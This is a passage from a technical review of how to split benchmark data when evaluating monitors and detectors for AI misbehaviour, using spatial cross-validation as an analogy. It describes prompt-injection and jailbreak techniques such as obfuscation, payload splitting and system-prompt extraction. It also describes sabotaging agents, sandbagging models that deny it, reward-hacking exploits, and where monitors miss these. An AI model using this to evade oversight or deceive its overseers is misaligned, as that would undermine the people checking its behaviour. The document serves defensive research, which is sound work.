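| 200 km blocks | 0.072 | 0.069 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
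| 422 km blocks | 0.029 | 0.017 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 600 km blocks | 0.038 | 0.033 | −0.33 | −0.32 |
| Environmental clusters | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

Blocks that matched the autocorrelation range did better than smaller or larger ones, and environmental clusters had the smallest gap. But the study covered only one plant, and the test data came from the same region in an earlier period, so the models never had to predict for an unsampled area. Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev also warn that environmental clusters may be unsuitable for long-range forecasts, in which the climate changes.

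*Random forest and spatial cross-validation performance in predicting species abundance distributions* (Mushagalusa, Fandohan and Glèlè Kakaï, 2024) found that testing on environmental clusters greatly understated how closely a model's predictions were related to the truth. A likely reason is that the simulated species depended on a single measured variable. Holding out a cluster then removes a whole range of that variable from the training data, perhaps all the highest values, so the model has to extrapolate. In the gentian study, which used 26 variables, a held-out cluster can still overlap the training data on most of them. Stock also notes mixed results elsewhere, where clusters of similar conditions worked best for crops but spatial blocks worked better for chlorophyll.

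Builders don't have to choose one or the other. In the manual for the software, Valavi, Elith and colleagues (2026), in *blockCV*, describe clustering on a blend of the two distances:

d² = (1 − w) × d²_env + w × d²_geo

Here d_env is the difference in conditions, d_geo is the geographic distance, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. A monitor builder could also combine the similarity of the transcripts' text with that of the tools the agents used, but nobody has established a sensible weight.

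The evidence on retraining is less clear than Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev suggest. They report in their abstract that the last-round model consistently gave lower errors, but in their tables retraining gave a smaller average gap in six of eight schemes, including three that also split the data by time. The last-round model had the higher rank correlation in seven of the eight. Its average AUC on the earlier period was higher than the retrained model's with 422- and 600-kilometre blocks, but lower with all three schemes that split by time.

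Retraining the monitor on all recorded types is probably better than keeping the last-round monitor, which would not have been trained on the types in the final fold. Those types may well occur again.

### Which blocks share a fold

Mushagalusa and colleagues disagree with Stock about how much the assignment of blocks to folds matters. They simulated counts of a species on a grid of 6,400 cells, with 250 datasets for each of 28 sets of conditions. They then drew random, regular and clustered samples. For clustered samples, checkerboard assignment usually gave the R² closest to the true value, and they recommend it for such data. For random or regular samples, ordinary random folds were good enough.

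In a checkerboard, the black squares form one fold and the white squares the other, so a test block always has training blocks along its sides. Random assignment sometimes puts neighbouring blocks in the same fold, which creates a larger test area whose centre is farther from the training data. When Mahoney and colleagues merged blocks into fewer folds, the estimated error rose gradually, then jumped whenever the assignment put an entire column of blocks in one fold. Assignment therefore matters to the extent that it changes the distance between the test and training data.

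The teams also differed in what they wanted to predict. Mushagalusa and colleagues calculated the true performance by training on a random 75% of the cells in a landscape and testing on the rest, so nearly every test cell had training cells close by. A checkerboard resembles that situation more than other block designs do. Stock calculated the true error over the whole Baltic, including areas far from most ship measurements. A checkerboard is less realistic for those areas because it puts training blocks on every side of a test block.

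The studies also used different measures. Stock reported only error measures, whereas the checkerboard's advantage was mainly in R². When autocorrelation was low, the RMSE hardly depended on the method. When autocorrelation was high, environmental clusters often gave a better estimate of modelling efficiency, which compares a model's errors with those of always predicting the mean.

The checkerboard result may also be partly a coincidence. The model that supplied the true values had trained on about 4,800 cells, whereas the samples contained at most 1,000, so an estimate from a sample could match those values because two errors cancelled out. Stock also found checkerboards slightly better than random assignment, so the two studies differ more on the size of the effect than on its direction.

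Monitor builders would face this choice if they put several failure types in each fold. Suppose a benchmark has 12 types in four families of three, such as a family of ways to game a test. If each of three folds contains one type from every family, each held-out type has two relatives in the training set. If each of four folds contains a whole family, a held-out type has no relatives in the training set. The first design tests whether the monitor can catch a new member of a known family, and the second tests whether it can catch a new family. Valavi and colleagues describe a function that merges existing groups into fewer folds, but it balances the folds by the number of groups or cases, so the builder would have to check which related types end up in the same fold.

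### Folds that copy the test set

A better check on a split is a test set that someone else chose and withheld. In *Re-entering Thirty Years of Spatial Prediction Contests and Designing the Next*, Castruccio (2026) ran 25 prediction methods on data from five past contests whose organizers had hidden the test values from entrants. Each method's settings came from cross-validation on the training data alone.

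One contest used a satellite image of land temperature in the south-central United States. The organizers laid the outline of another day's clouds over the image and withheld the 42,740 pixels beneath it, so the test pixels formed large gaps. The other 105,569 pixels were left for training. Castruccio made similar folds by randomly shifting and flipping the cloud outline and holding out the training pixels it covered.

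Castruccio chose these folds with the distance-matching method of Milà and colleagues, using only the pixels' locations. The mismatch with the real test distances, relative to the average test distance, was 0.14 for cloud-shaped folds, 0.84 for random folds and 8.0 for generic clusters. The clusters were so large that the methods had to predict much farther from the data than in the contest.

With cloud-shaped folds, the rank correlation between cross-validation and test scores was 0.73 across 28 entries. With generic clusters it was −0.35 across 19 entries, so choosing by cross-validation would have been worse than choosing at random. Castruccio calls this comparison indicative only, because the cluster results came from an earlier set of runs that differed in other ways. The cloud-shaped folds were also chosen after a first round of test scores.

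Even these folds underestimated the test errors by a median of 21%. They also failed to identify the best method. A team that relied on them would have submitted regression kriging, a classical statistical method, and finished third, although three other entries would have beaten the best published score.

In the other contests, the test points were scattered among the training points, and random folds matched them best. With random folds, the rank correlation was 0.92 or higher on the simulated data of the most recent contest, but only 0.07 and 0.27 on two small sets of real measurements, which had 100 and 200 training stations. Even a well-matched split evidently can't rank methods reliably when data are scarce and the methods perform almost equally well. Many monitor benchmarks have thousands of transcripts but few failure types, so they may resemble the small contests more than their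 size suggests.

Castruccio also used a correlogram of the prediction errors to check the uncertainty of the test scores. The method divides the test points into 50 blocks and resamples whole blocks to see how much the score varies. This works only if the blocks are wider than the distance over which errors are correlated, which Castruccio took as the point where the correlation falls below 0.1. On the temperature data, the blocks were barely that wide. One entry, a neural network that works on a graph of neighbouring pixels, had a statistically clear lead only with 100 smaller blocks, the least trustworthy setting. Similarly, a builder who compares two monitors should resample whole failure types, since resampling single transcripts could make a chance difference look reliable.

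### Error at different distances

Stock recommends trying several block sizes when neither a correlogram nor knowledge of the region suggests a clear answer. This produces a curve of error against separation distance, like the one Ploton and colleagues drew for African forests. If the curve never levels off, no single block size is correct, and the benchmark builder has to decide which distances matter in use.

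The curve needs a control because larger blocks leave less training data, which can raise the error even when distance has no effect. A builder could remove the same number of training cases at random and measure how much the error rises. Only the rise beyond that amount would be due to separation.

Distance from the data can also change which model is best. In the temperature contest, about a quarter of all entries were within 5% of the best one near the edges of the cloud gaps, but only one was within 5% at eight or more grid cells from the data. The graph network was less accurate than kriging at the edges but the most accurate entry deep inside the gaps. Pixels more than seven cells deep made up only a fifth of the test set but accounted for about two-fifths of the squared error. A split that tested only short distances would have missed the network's main advantage. Similarly, a monitor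 could be mediocre on familiar failure types but the best available on unfamiliar ones.

Valavi and colleagues include a diagnostic for checking a split before training a model. It finds the median distance from points on the map to their nearest sample, then reports the share of each fold's test points that are closer than that to the training data. A fold with a high share is probably too easy. The diagnostic can measure distance in geographic space or predictor space, and the second option would be possible with transcript embeddings.

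But folds can imitate large distances only if some of the samples are that far apart, as Meyer and Pebesma (2022) point out in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*. When the samples form a few clusters, the long distances all come from the same few pairs of clusters and supply little independent information. For a monitor, the far end of the curve might depend on two or three unusual failure types, however many transcripts each has.

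### The area of applicability

Meyer and Pebesma therefore want mapmakers to grey out everything outside the model's area of applicability, where conditions differ too much from the training data. They set out a procedure for drawing the boundary in 2021, in *Predicting into unknown space?*. It starts with a dissimilarity index for each new place:

DI = distance to the nearest training case / average distance between training cases

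Both distances are in the space of the predictors, which the procedure puts on a common scale and then weights by their importance to the model. A difference in rainfall therefore counts for more if the model relies heavily on rainfall. An index of 0 means that a training case has the same conditions as the new case, and an index of 1 means that the nearest training case is as far away as training cases typically are from each other.

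The threshold comes from the training cases themselves. Each one gets an index too, but its nearest neighbour has to come from a different cross-validation fold. The threshold is the highest of these values after removing outliers, which are values above:

Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁)

Q₁ and Q₃ are the lower and upper quartiles, the values below which a quarter and three-quarters of the training indices lie.

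The blocks therefore help to determine where the score applies. Suppose that under leave-one-type-out, the index has quartiles of 0.2 and 0.4 across a monitor's training transcripts. The outlier limit is 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.2, or 0.7. If the highest training index below that limit is 0.68, a new transcript with an index of 0.6 is inside the area where the score applies. Under a random split, near-copies in other folds might reduce the quartiles to 0.02 and 0.06. The limit would be 0.12, and the same transcript would be well outside the area. The random-split score is higher but applies only to transcripts that closely resemble the training data.

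To use the index on transcripts, a company would first have to find suitable predictors. Even then, a new kind of sabotage hidden in ordinary-looking code could have a very low index.

### Estimating error and choosing a model

The block size that best estimates error may not be the best for choosing between models. Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev's 600-kilometre blocks gave AUCs that were on average within 0.04 of those on the later test, but ranked the settings roughly in reverse. Castruccio's cloud-shaped folds gave estimates that were too optimistic by a median of 21%, but ranked the entries fairly well. Estimates that are too optimistic by the same amount for every model don't change the ranking.

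To see when it does harm, let T be a model's true error and O its optimism, so that cross-validation reports T − O. If model A is truly better than model B, cross-validation will prefer A only if:

O_B − O_A < T_B − T_A

Suppose monitor A misses 30% of misbehavior in use and monitor B misses 40%. Under a random split, A appears to miss 25% and B only 15%, because B has learned to recognize templates. The split understates A's miss rate by 5 percentage points and B's by 25. That 20-point difference is larger than A's true 10-point advantage, so the builders choose B. With better blocks, the apparent miss rates might be 27% for A and 24% for B. Both estimates are closer to the truth, but the builders would still choose B.

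The results were similar in the Baltic. Large blocks correctly ranked the linear model above the plain forest in more than 98% of datasets, while random folds did so in 86% or 93%, depending on the error measure. When the forest with coordinates was also a candidate, random folds wrongly ranked it first in more than 99% of datasets. Splitting by subbasin worked best, but it still ranked that forest first in over half of the datasets by percentage error and over 80% by RMSE.

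Monitor builders are therefore safer removing known shortcuts before training, such as the source dataset's name or formatting peculiar to one template, than relying on a blocked split to penalize their use. They could also check how much each candidate's score falls from the random split to the blocked one. A candidate whose score falls much further than the others' has probably learned more about the particular templates or datasets, so any lead it still has is somewhat suspect.

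A split can also rank some kinds of model much better than others, which an average doesn't show. With random folds, the gentian study's rank correlation was 0.85 for gradient boosting and −0.47 for LightGBM. With 422-kilometre blocks, it was 0.82 for gradient boosting, 0.48 for LightGBM and 0.06 for random forests. A split that ranks prompted language models correctly might therefore rank small trained classifiers incorrectly, so builders who compare both kinds would need to check each separately.

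Cross-validation can't reward a model for handling something the training data barely contain. Another of the contests simulated a release of radioactivity that raised the readings at nine monitoring stations, but entrants could see only two of them. When Castruccio tuned ordinary kriging on the visible stations, cross-validation selected a version that predicted the same value everywhere. This was reasonable for the background radiation at nearly all the visible stations but useless for locating the release. A benchmark dominated by easily recognized failures could similarly favour a monitor that misses the rare ones, which is a reason to score each failure type separately before averaging.

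Choosing the best of many candidates also makes the winner's score too optimistic, because part of its lead usually comes from luck on the test cases. With enough failure types, builders could use some to choose the monitor and its threshold and the rest to estimate its detection rate. But if they have only twelve, every type they reserve for that estimate leaves one fewer for training and comparing the candidates.

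## Experiments on detectors of attacks and misbehavior

Researchers have also scored AI safety detectors under more than one split. Most of these detectors check prompts, not agents' actions. They look for jailbreaks, which try to get a model to break its safety rules, and prompt injections, which insert an attacker's instructions into text the model is processing. Fewer experiments cover detectors of lies, sabotage and reward hacking, though these detectors are more like agent monitors.

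A prompt detector usually judges one short message, while a monitor reads a long record of what an agent did, so the size of an effect in prompt data poorly predicts its size in transcripts. The cause of the effect is more likely to be the same for transcripts, because both kinds of benchmark combine batches of examples that different teams collected or generated in their own ways.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

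For *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Some datasets consist of harmful requests or jailbreaks, and others contain instructions hidden in emails, code or tool output. The benign datasets include office emails and everyday questions.

The main detector was a linear probe, a simple kind of activation probe. For Llama-3.1-8B, it took 4,096 activations from the model's final layer at the end of the user's message, multiplied each by a learned weight, and converted the sum into a probability that the prompt was malicious.

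Random five-fold cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.996. The official test sets that come with six of the datasets gave 0.997, but their prompts have the same sources as the training prompts. Under leave-one-dataset-out, the AUC was 0.912. (Fomin merged two similar datasets, leaving 17 blocks.) The gap was similar or larger for probes on three other models:

| Model | AUC, random folds | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Gap in points |
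|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

These averages hide large differences between datasets. For one collection of injections and jailbreaks, accuracy was 94.5% on the official test set but 69.1% when the whole dataset was held out. For another, the figures were 97.9% and 96.7%. The difficulty of a dataset also depends on the model, so builders can't assume that a failure type one monitor catches easily will be easy for another. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which hides instructions in tool outputs, while the probe on the smaller Qwen model caught none.

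Fomin calculated the AUC of 0.912 by pooling the scores of 17 probes, each trained on different data, so a score of 0.3 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.3 from another. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. Part of the fall in AUC may therefore come from mismatched scales and not from an inability to tell attacks from benign prompts. The mismatch would still be a problem for a company, which has to set its threshold before it meets a new attack. Mismatched scales also can't fully explain the fall, because the AUC within single held-out datasets, where all the scores come from one probe, was as low as 0.655.

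*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) repeated the comparison on 29 datasets with 168,440 prompts. The AUC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92 across five probe designs, and the results varied mainly with which dataset was held out. This is only a partial replication, because Fomin worked on both studies and both used public prompt datasets.

### Identifying the source of a prompt

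Fomin trained a classifier to identify the dataset each prompt came from, which is equivalent to Ploton and colleagues' test of predicting a forest pixel's location from its predictors. The classifier was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a much longer list of numbers that are mostly zero and easier to interpret. With the raw activations that the main probe uses, accuracy was 89.1%.

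In this benchmark, a prompt's source strongly predicts its label, because six of the datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely benign. Based on the published class shares, always choosing the more common label for each source would be correct for about 90% of the prompts. A probe could therefore do well under a random split while learning very little about attacks.

To find out which features depended on particular datasets, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full probe with its weight after leaving out each dataset in turn:

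r = the smallest value of wᵢ / w over all datasets i

Here w is the feature's weight in the probe trained on all the datasets, and wᵢ is its weight when dataset i is left out. A feature with r near 1 is stable. One feature that seemed to separate malicious from benign prompts well had an r of only 0.03, because its weight fell almost to zero when one dataset was left out. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had an r of 0.5 or less.

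But removing all 14 hardly changed the AUC on held-out datasets, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. The probe could have relied on the source, but the evidence that it did is only suggestive.

Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the datasets, balancing the attack categories, and training against an adversary that predicts the source dataset. They changed average accuracy on held-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst remedy, deleting the 16 directions in activation space that best identified the source, raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one dataset of email attacks and lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect, so the directions that identify a dataset seem to also carry information about attacks. Monitor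 builders who remove known shortcuts before training therefore probably can't remove every trace of the source without losing some of that information.

A monitor benchmark that pairs misbehaving and benign solutions to each request, as AutoMonitor-Bench does, makes this shortcut less effective because the source no longer predicts the label. Pairing may not eliminate the gap, since accuracy on the five prompt datasets with a reasonable mix of malicious and benign cases was still 12.5 points lower under leave-one-dataset-out than under random folds.

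### Datasets and categories as blocks

Fomin then held out whole categories of attack, which is more like leave-one-type-out. Average accuracy was 2.6 points lower than with single datasets held out, but almost all categories changed much less than one did:

| Category held out | Accuracy, one dataset out | Accuracy, whole category out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
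| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The harmful requests come from two datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, whose prompts produce similar activations. When Fomin held out only one, similar prompts from the other stayed in the training set, just as neighboring plots do when a spatial block is too small. For this category, holding out one dataset was evidently not enough to test detection of a new type.

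For jailbreaks and indirect injections (instructions hidden in material such as emails or tool outputs), the larger block made almost no difference, possibly because these categories group datasets with little in common. Accuracy varied more within categories than between them. For example, InjecAgent and BIPIA both contain indirect injections, but the probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent and was right on only 63% of BIPIA. If a monitor benchmark's failure types are equally mixed, holding out a whole type may test little more than holding out one of its source datasets.

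Holding out a larger block of datasets can raise a score. Accuracy on LLMail, a dataset of attacks in emails, was 9.9 points higher when the other two indirect-injection datasets were also missing from training. Fomin suggests that those two datasets had supplied a confusing signal. A score from larger blocks is therefore not necessarily a lower bound on performance.

Using whole datasets as blocks can also leave overlap between them, because leaving out one dataset does not remove copies of its prompts from the others. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign, and expects that deleting them would widen the gap. Builders of a monitor benchmark would need to run a similar search for duplicates after choosing the blocks, and this search would serve as a simple buffer.

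### New attack types and new wording

In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) generated a dataset of 5,441 prompts designed to keep a classifier from relying on an instruction's position or on words such as "ignore" and "override". Most of the prompts give a model a task and a quoted document, with an extra instruction either inside the document or after it. Malicious and benign instructions appear in both places, and benign prompts also use those words. Akhi then trained DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, to classify the prompts.

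Accuracy was 100% on a random 10% of the training pool that was held back, but 75.5% on a separate test set that included three attack types missing from training. The first type was obfuscation, in which the attacker encodes the instruction or writes it backwards. The second was payload splitting, in which the attacker divides the instruction between two variables and has the model reassemble it. The third was attacks in other languages, of which there were only eight.

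New attack types may not account for all of the 24.5-point difference between the two tests, because the prompts also differed in other ways. In the random split, 70.1% of the test prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt. The separate test set used new documents, new attack wording and new benign instructions.

Akhi's results by category roughly separate the effect of unfamiliar attack types from the effect of new wording. The classifier caught every attack of the two familiar types in the separate test set, even though the documents and wording were new. Among the unfamiliar types, it caught 88.1% of payload-splitting attacks but only 18.2% of obfuscated ones. Missed obfuscated attacks make up about 80% of all errors. Many of the remaining errors come from harmless instructions inside documents, 21.5% of which the classifier flagged. That category was in the training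 set, so the new wording is a likely cause. Most of the gap therefore comes from unfamiliar attack types, and nearly all of that part comes from obfuscation.

A rule that calls every prompt malicious gets an F1 of 79.5% on this test set, higher than the classifier's 77.9%. Two-thirds of the prompts are attacks, and F1 doesn't count benign prompts that are correctly let through. The rule would be useless in practice because it flags every benign prompt, whereas the classifier flagged about 6%. Detection rate and false positive rate are more informative for monitors, since neither changes with the share of misbehaving cases in the test set.

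### What a few examples can teach

Akhi also found that adding 24 examples of obfuscation and payload splitting to the training set raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a subset containing the remaining attacks of those types and the benign prompts. Extra examples of the familiar types had no clear benefit. Training on a quarter of the original data gave 76.2% accuracy on the full test set, and training on all of it gave 75.5%. This fits the earlier argument that adding failure types to a benchmark is more useful than adding transcripts of existing ones.

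Accuracy still rose from 80.6% to 97.6% when Akhi tested only attacks whose lead-in phrases, encodings and variable names were absent from the 24 examples, so the classifier had not merely memorized particular templates. But none of the added examples was harmless, so Akhi wrote 200 more prompts in unfamiliar formats, half of them harmless. Detection of malicious encoded prompts rose from 23.3% to 96.0%, but the share of harmless encoded prompts flagged also rose, from 8.0% to 90.7%, because the classifier had learned to treat encoding itself as an attack.

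Monitor builders could easily make the same mistake. If every training transcript in which an agent edits a test file is labeled "reward hacking", the monitor may flag agents whose users asked them to repair a test. A benchmark without such benign transcripts would show the higher detection rate but not these false alarms. Each failure type therefore needs benign cases that look like it, and builders should keep some of those cases out of training too.

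It is also hard to tell which attacks are new to a ready-made classifier. In Akhi's comparison, version 2 of a detector from the company ProtectAI scored 93.6% on the same test set and caught every obfuscated attack. Obfuscation was new to Akhi's classifier, but ProtectAI's training data probably covered more attack types and may have included it. The same uncertainty affects any monitor that is a prompted language model, because its builders can leave sandbagging out of their own examples but can't remove what the model learned about it in its original training.

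### Near-perfect scores on unseen attacks

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no loss in performance on new attack families. Its system, AdvGuard, looks for people trying to extract a chatbot's hidden system prompt. These attackers often send many versions of the same request, so AdvGuard links each query to the most similar earlier one, and a neural network classifies the resulting pattern of links. When the researchers left each of four attack families out of training in turn, AdvGuard caught an average of 99.98% of the unseen attacks with no false positives.

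However, only the attacks were new. The researchers randomly split a single pool of benign prompts into 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing. A classifier could learn the patterns in this pool and flag anything else. It would then produce almost no false positives on the benign test prompts and catch any attack that differed from the pool, whatever its family. The random split of the benign prompts could explain both figures.

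Two comparisons make this plausible, though neither proves it. Fomin's probe wrongly flagged 5.8% of benign prompts with one benign dataset held out, and 9.5% with all five held out. When Nayan and colleagues mixed attacks into streams of benign queries without withholding any attack family, AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of the attacks, with false positive rates up to 3.4%. A detector would not normally do better on unfamiliar attacks, so the held-out test was probably easier. This comparison is imperfect because the streams contained nine benign queries for every attack, while the held-out test had equal numbers of benign and malicious link patterns.

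Another, more favourable explanation is that a new attack family may resemble the old ones in the only respect that matters to AdvGuard's final classifier. The classifier uses the similarity between queries but not their wording, and all four families probably involve many similar queries. AdvGuard also scored close to 100% in random splits of other attack data, so there was little inflation in the score for a harder split to expose. To distinguish the two explanations, the researchers could hold out a benign dataset together with each attack family, ideally a dataset in which honest users keep rewording a request.

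*Rift* (2026) reports a similar result for lies. Researchers trained a probe on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) and tested it on each of the other two. The AUC was 1.000 in all six pairings. But the lies shared a template, and the researchers acknowledge that the probe may have learned to recognize it. Splitting by subject left the template in both the training and test data, so the split may have been hardly more demanding than a random one.

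### From one kind of lie to another

Transfer is much worse when the kind of lie also changes. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) contains lies that language models told for different reasons and about different things. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) used four parts of Liars' Bench to test probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B.

For one design, they followed each answer with a question about whether it was deceptive, filled in "No" as the model's reply, and gave the activations at the end to a probe. They trained one version of the probe on other collections of lies. To get an upper bound, they trained another on a random half of each part and tested it on the other half. The table gives the AUCs for activations from about a fifth of the way through the model's layers.

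| What the model lies about | Trained on other lies | Trained on half of the same part |
|---|---|---|
| A trait, such as being human | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a question about hazardous science | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.42 | 0.94 |

Probes that read the answer itself had AUCs from 0.12 to 0.84 on unfamiliar lies. They did worst when models denied hazardous knowledge, with AUCs of 0.12 to 0.19. An AUC of 0.12 means that, when comparing an honest answer with a lie, the probe gives the honest one the higher lie score 88% of the time. Reversing its output would make it a fairly good detector, but a builder would need labelled examples of the new lie to know to reverse it. In the African forests, by contrast, the model's predictions far from any sample were uninformative but not reversed.

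Training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations never gave the best result. This need not contradict Akhi's finding that wider coverage helps, because Akhi added examples of the attack types that were in the test. Moustafa and colleagues used only types that differed from the test lies, and trained on only about 1,000 examples from that collection. Adding failure types to a benchmark gives a better basis for predicting performance on a new type, but it doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch it.

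*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tests a probe trained on other deception data. Its AUC was 0.874 on one insider-trading scenario, 0.706 on a second, and 0.606 on sandbagging. Five-fold cross-validation within each target gave 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect every target, but the transferred probe relied on the wrong part of it. The second insider-trading scenario was the easiest under random folds, yet the probe transferred to it much worse than to the first. A good random-split score for a failure type is evidently a poor predictor of whether a monitor would have caught that type without training on it.

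Named categories may also be a crude measure of how similar two kinds of deception are. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained a probe for each of 16 types of deception and tested every probe on every type, with new wording in the test prompts. The probe trained for a type ranked among the best three on that type in only 8 of 16 cases. Chance would give about three cases, but in the other eight, at least three probes trained for other types did better. If other failure types behave the same way, a leave-one-type-out test may leave a very similar type in the training set under a different name.

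### From lies to sabotage

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence of transfer to agent misbehavior. The researchers trained probes on up to 152,980 transcripts from 28 families. About half of the transcripts contain a statement the model had reason to believe was false, and many of these statements are yes-or-no answers to questions about an earlier part of the conversation. The researchers then tested the probes on agents that secretly pursued a harmful side task while doing ordinary work.

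After each of the agent's actions, the researchers asked whether it had done anything the user hadn't requested, and compared the probe's score for the reply "No" with its score for "Yes". The best AUC was 0.987 across 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, a set of sabotage tests, and 0.980 on a second set, BashArena. The strongest monitors that read only the text of the agents' actions reached 0.977 on SHADE-Arena and 0.976 on BashArena.

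The follow-up question probably explains much of this success. An agent that has sabotaged its task and then answers "No" is stating a falsehood, and the probes had learned to detect falsehoods, so they can flag the answer even if the sabotage itself looks nothing like the training transcripts. The distance between failure types therefore depends partly on the monitor's input, and builders may be able to reduce it by changing that input.

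The test depended partly on the environments used. On BashArena, Hollinsworth and colleagues used a more specific question about a hidden side task, because the general one caused false positives in long runs. A company facing an unknown failure might not know which question to ask. The agents had also received explicit instructions to pursue the side task, so the information that they had done so was presumably available to them.

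The probes performed worse on one model trained to underperform secretly at mathematics and deny it. Their AUC for its denials was 0.63, rising to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behavior. The researchers think the model may not have believed it had the goal until it saw the example. If so, a probe for conscious falsehoods would have had nothing to detect before then, and this approach may fail for misbehavior that an agent does not recognize in itself.

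### Reward hacking in agent transcripts

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines eleven datasets on reward hacking, including METR's MALT. Several datasets use the same prompt for a hacked and a clean answer, so a random split can put identical prompts in the training and test sets. *RH-Detect* keeps identical prompts in the same set and also holds out entire sources.

They first tested six language models as monitors, without further training, on 5,021 cases from six sources. The best had an AUC of 0.962. But for the four strongest models tested on every source, accuracy was 10.7 to 15.9 points lower on the two sources with transcripts of agents using tools, and detection rates were 24.7 to 28.4 points lower.

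Near-copies in a training set can't explain this drop, because the researchers did no training. Agent transcripts may be harder to judge, though the sources also differ in length, task and labelling. MALT supplied only about 8% of the cases, so the overall AUC depends mostly on shorter exchanges. A company that wants to monitor agents would need to score agent transcripts separately or give them more weight, even if it had split the data carefully.

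Quan and colleagues also held out one source at a time and trained a model on the rest. Training improved the model's average AUC on five of the six held-out sources, a much better result than for transfer between kinds of lie. However, the sources share several categories of reward hacking, so the experiment mainly tests whether a monitor can recognize known forms of cheating in another team's data.

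*Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tests monitoring on an exploit that was new to the monitor. A written rule combined with a capable language model caught every known exploit, with one false alarm in 35, but neither part caught the new one, called padding. The language model usually noticed the agent's action and described it correctly, but apparently didn't recognize it as cheating. The test used one artificial task and only 35 episodes with the new exploit, so it can't show how common this failure is.

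### Instructions as training data

Splitting is more complicated when the monitor is a language model with written instructions. Fomin asked Llama-3.1-8B to judge 10,054 prompts, using four versions of the instructions. All the malicious prompts were indirect injections.

| Instructions | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic request to classify the prompt | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Mentions indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
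| Includes three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Casts the model as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The security-analyst version flagged 91.1% of the benign emails from one dataset, so its high detection rate came partly from flagging nearly everything in that format. *Hacking or Just Failing?* reports a similar tradeoff. Every change to a small monitor's prompt either increased both the cheating it caught and the honest failures it flagged, or decreased both.

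Mentioning indirect injection, by contrast, more than doubled the detection rate and lowered the false positive rate. A written description can evidently substitute in part for training examples. If builders hold out all their sandbagging transcripts but leave a sentence about sandbagging in the monitor's instructions, they have not held out that failure type. In each round of leave-one-type-out, they would have to delete any descriptions and examples of the held-out type, and preferably have someone who hasn't seen the held-out transcripts revise the instructions.

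Quan and colleagues found that removing the written reasoning from transcripts raised one small model's AUC from 0.779 to 0.849 but lowered a stronger model's from 0.977 to 0.950. Because the best input format can differ between models, builders should choose it, like the threshold, without using the held-out failure type.

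## How current monitor benchmarks are divided, and what deployment records add

Recent benchmarks for agent monitors mostly hold out solutions, tasks or source datasets, and seldom hold out a whole failure type. AI companies' records of real failures could supply some of the missing held-out types, because the companies discovered many of those failures only months after they happened.

### AutoMonitor-Bench

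AutoMonitor-Bench contains 3,010 items in 1,505 pairs, each with a misbehaving and a benign response to the same request. Yang and colleagues sort the pairs into three categories. Safety and permission violations include helping with a harmful request and writing insecure code. Sycophancy and bias cover answers that follow a misleading hint. In specification gaming, a model exploits a loophole in how its work will be judged instead of doing what the task was for.

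Yang and colleagues had 22 language models (12 proprietary and 10 open-source) judge the items without training any of the models on the benchmark. One of their two prompts asked only for a verdict, and the other also asked the monitor to quote evidence.

| Category | Items | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and permission violations | 1,172 | Lowest, especially when the monitor must quote evidence | Rises sharply when the monitor must quote evidence |
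| Sycophancy and bias | 962 | High under both prompts | Low under both prompts |
| Specification gaming | 876 | Moderate, but varies widely between models | Moderate, but varies widely between models |

Across the whole benchmark, miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-alarm rates, with a correlation of −0.54. Newer models have overtaken many of the models tested, so the differences between categories are probably more informative than the rates themselves.

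Anyone who tunes a monitor on these items should keep both responses to a request in the same set. Near-copies split between the training and test sets usually make a score too high, but these pairs could make it too low because the two responses have opposite labels. If the misbehaving response is in the training set and the benign one is in the test set, a monitor that has memorized the request will wrongly flag the benign one. A random five-fold split would separate about 80% of the pairs.

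The sycophancy items allow a different shortcut. Yang and colleagues took questions with known answers and added a hint pointing to a wrong one, such as a user saying they are certain the answer is D. A response counts as misbehavior if it gives the hinted answer and as benign if it gives the correct one. A monitor could therefore get every item right by flagging any answer that agrees with the hint. Holding out all the science questions wouldn't expose this, because the hints work the same way in every subject. The builders would need to add benign items in which the user's suggestion is correct.

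### Training on one category and testing on another

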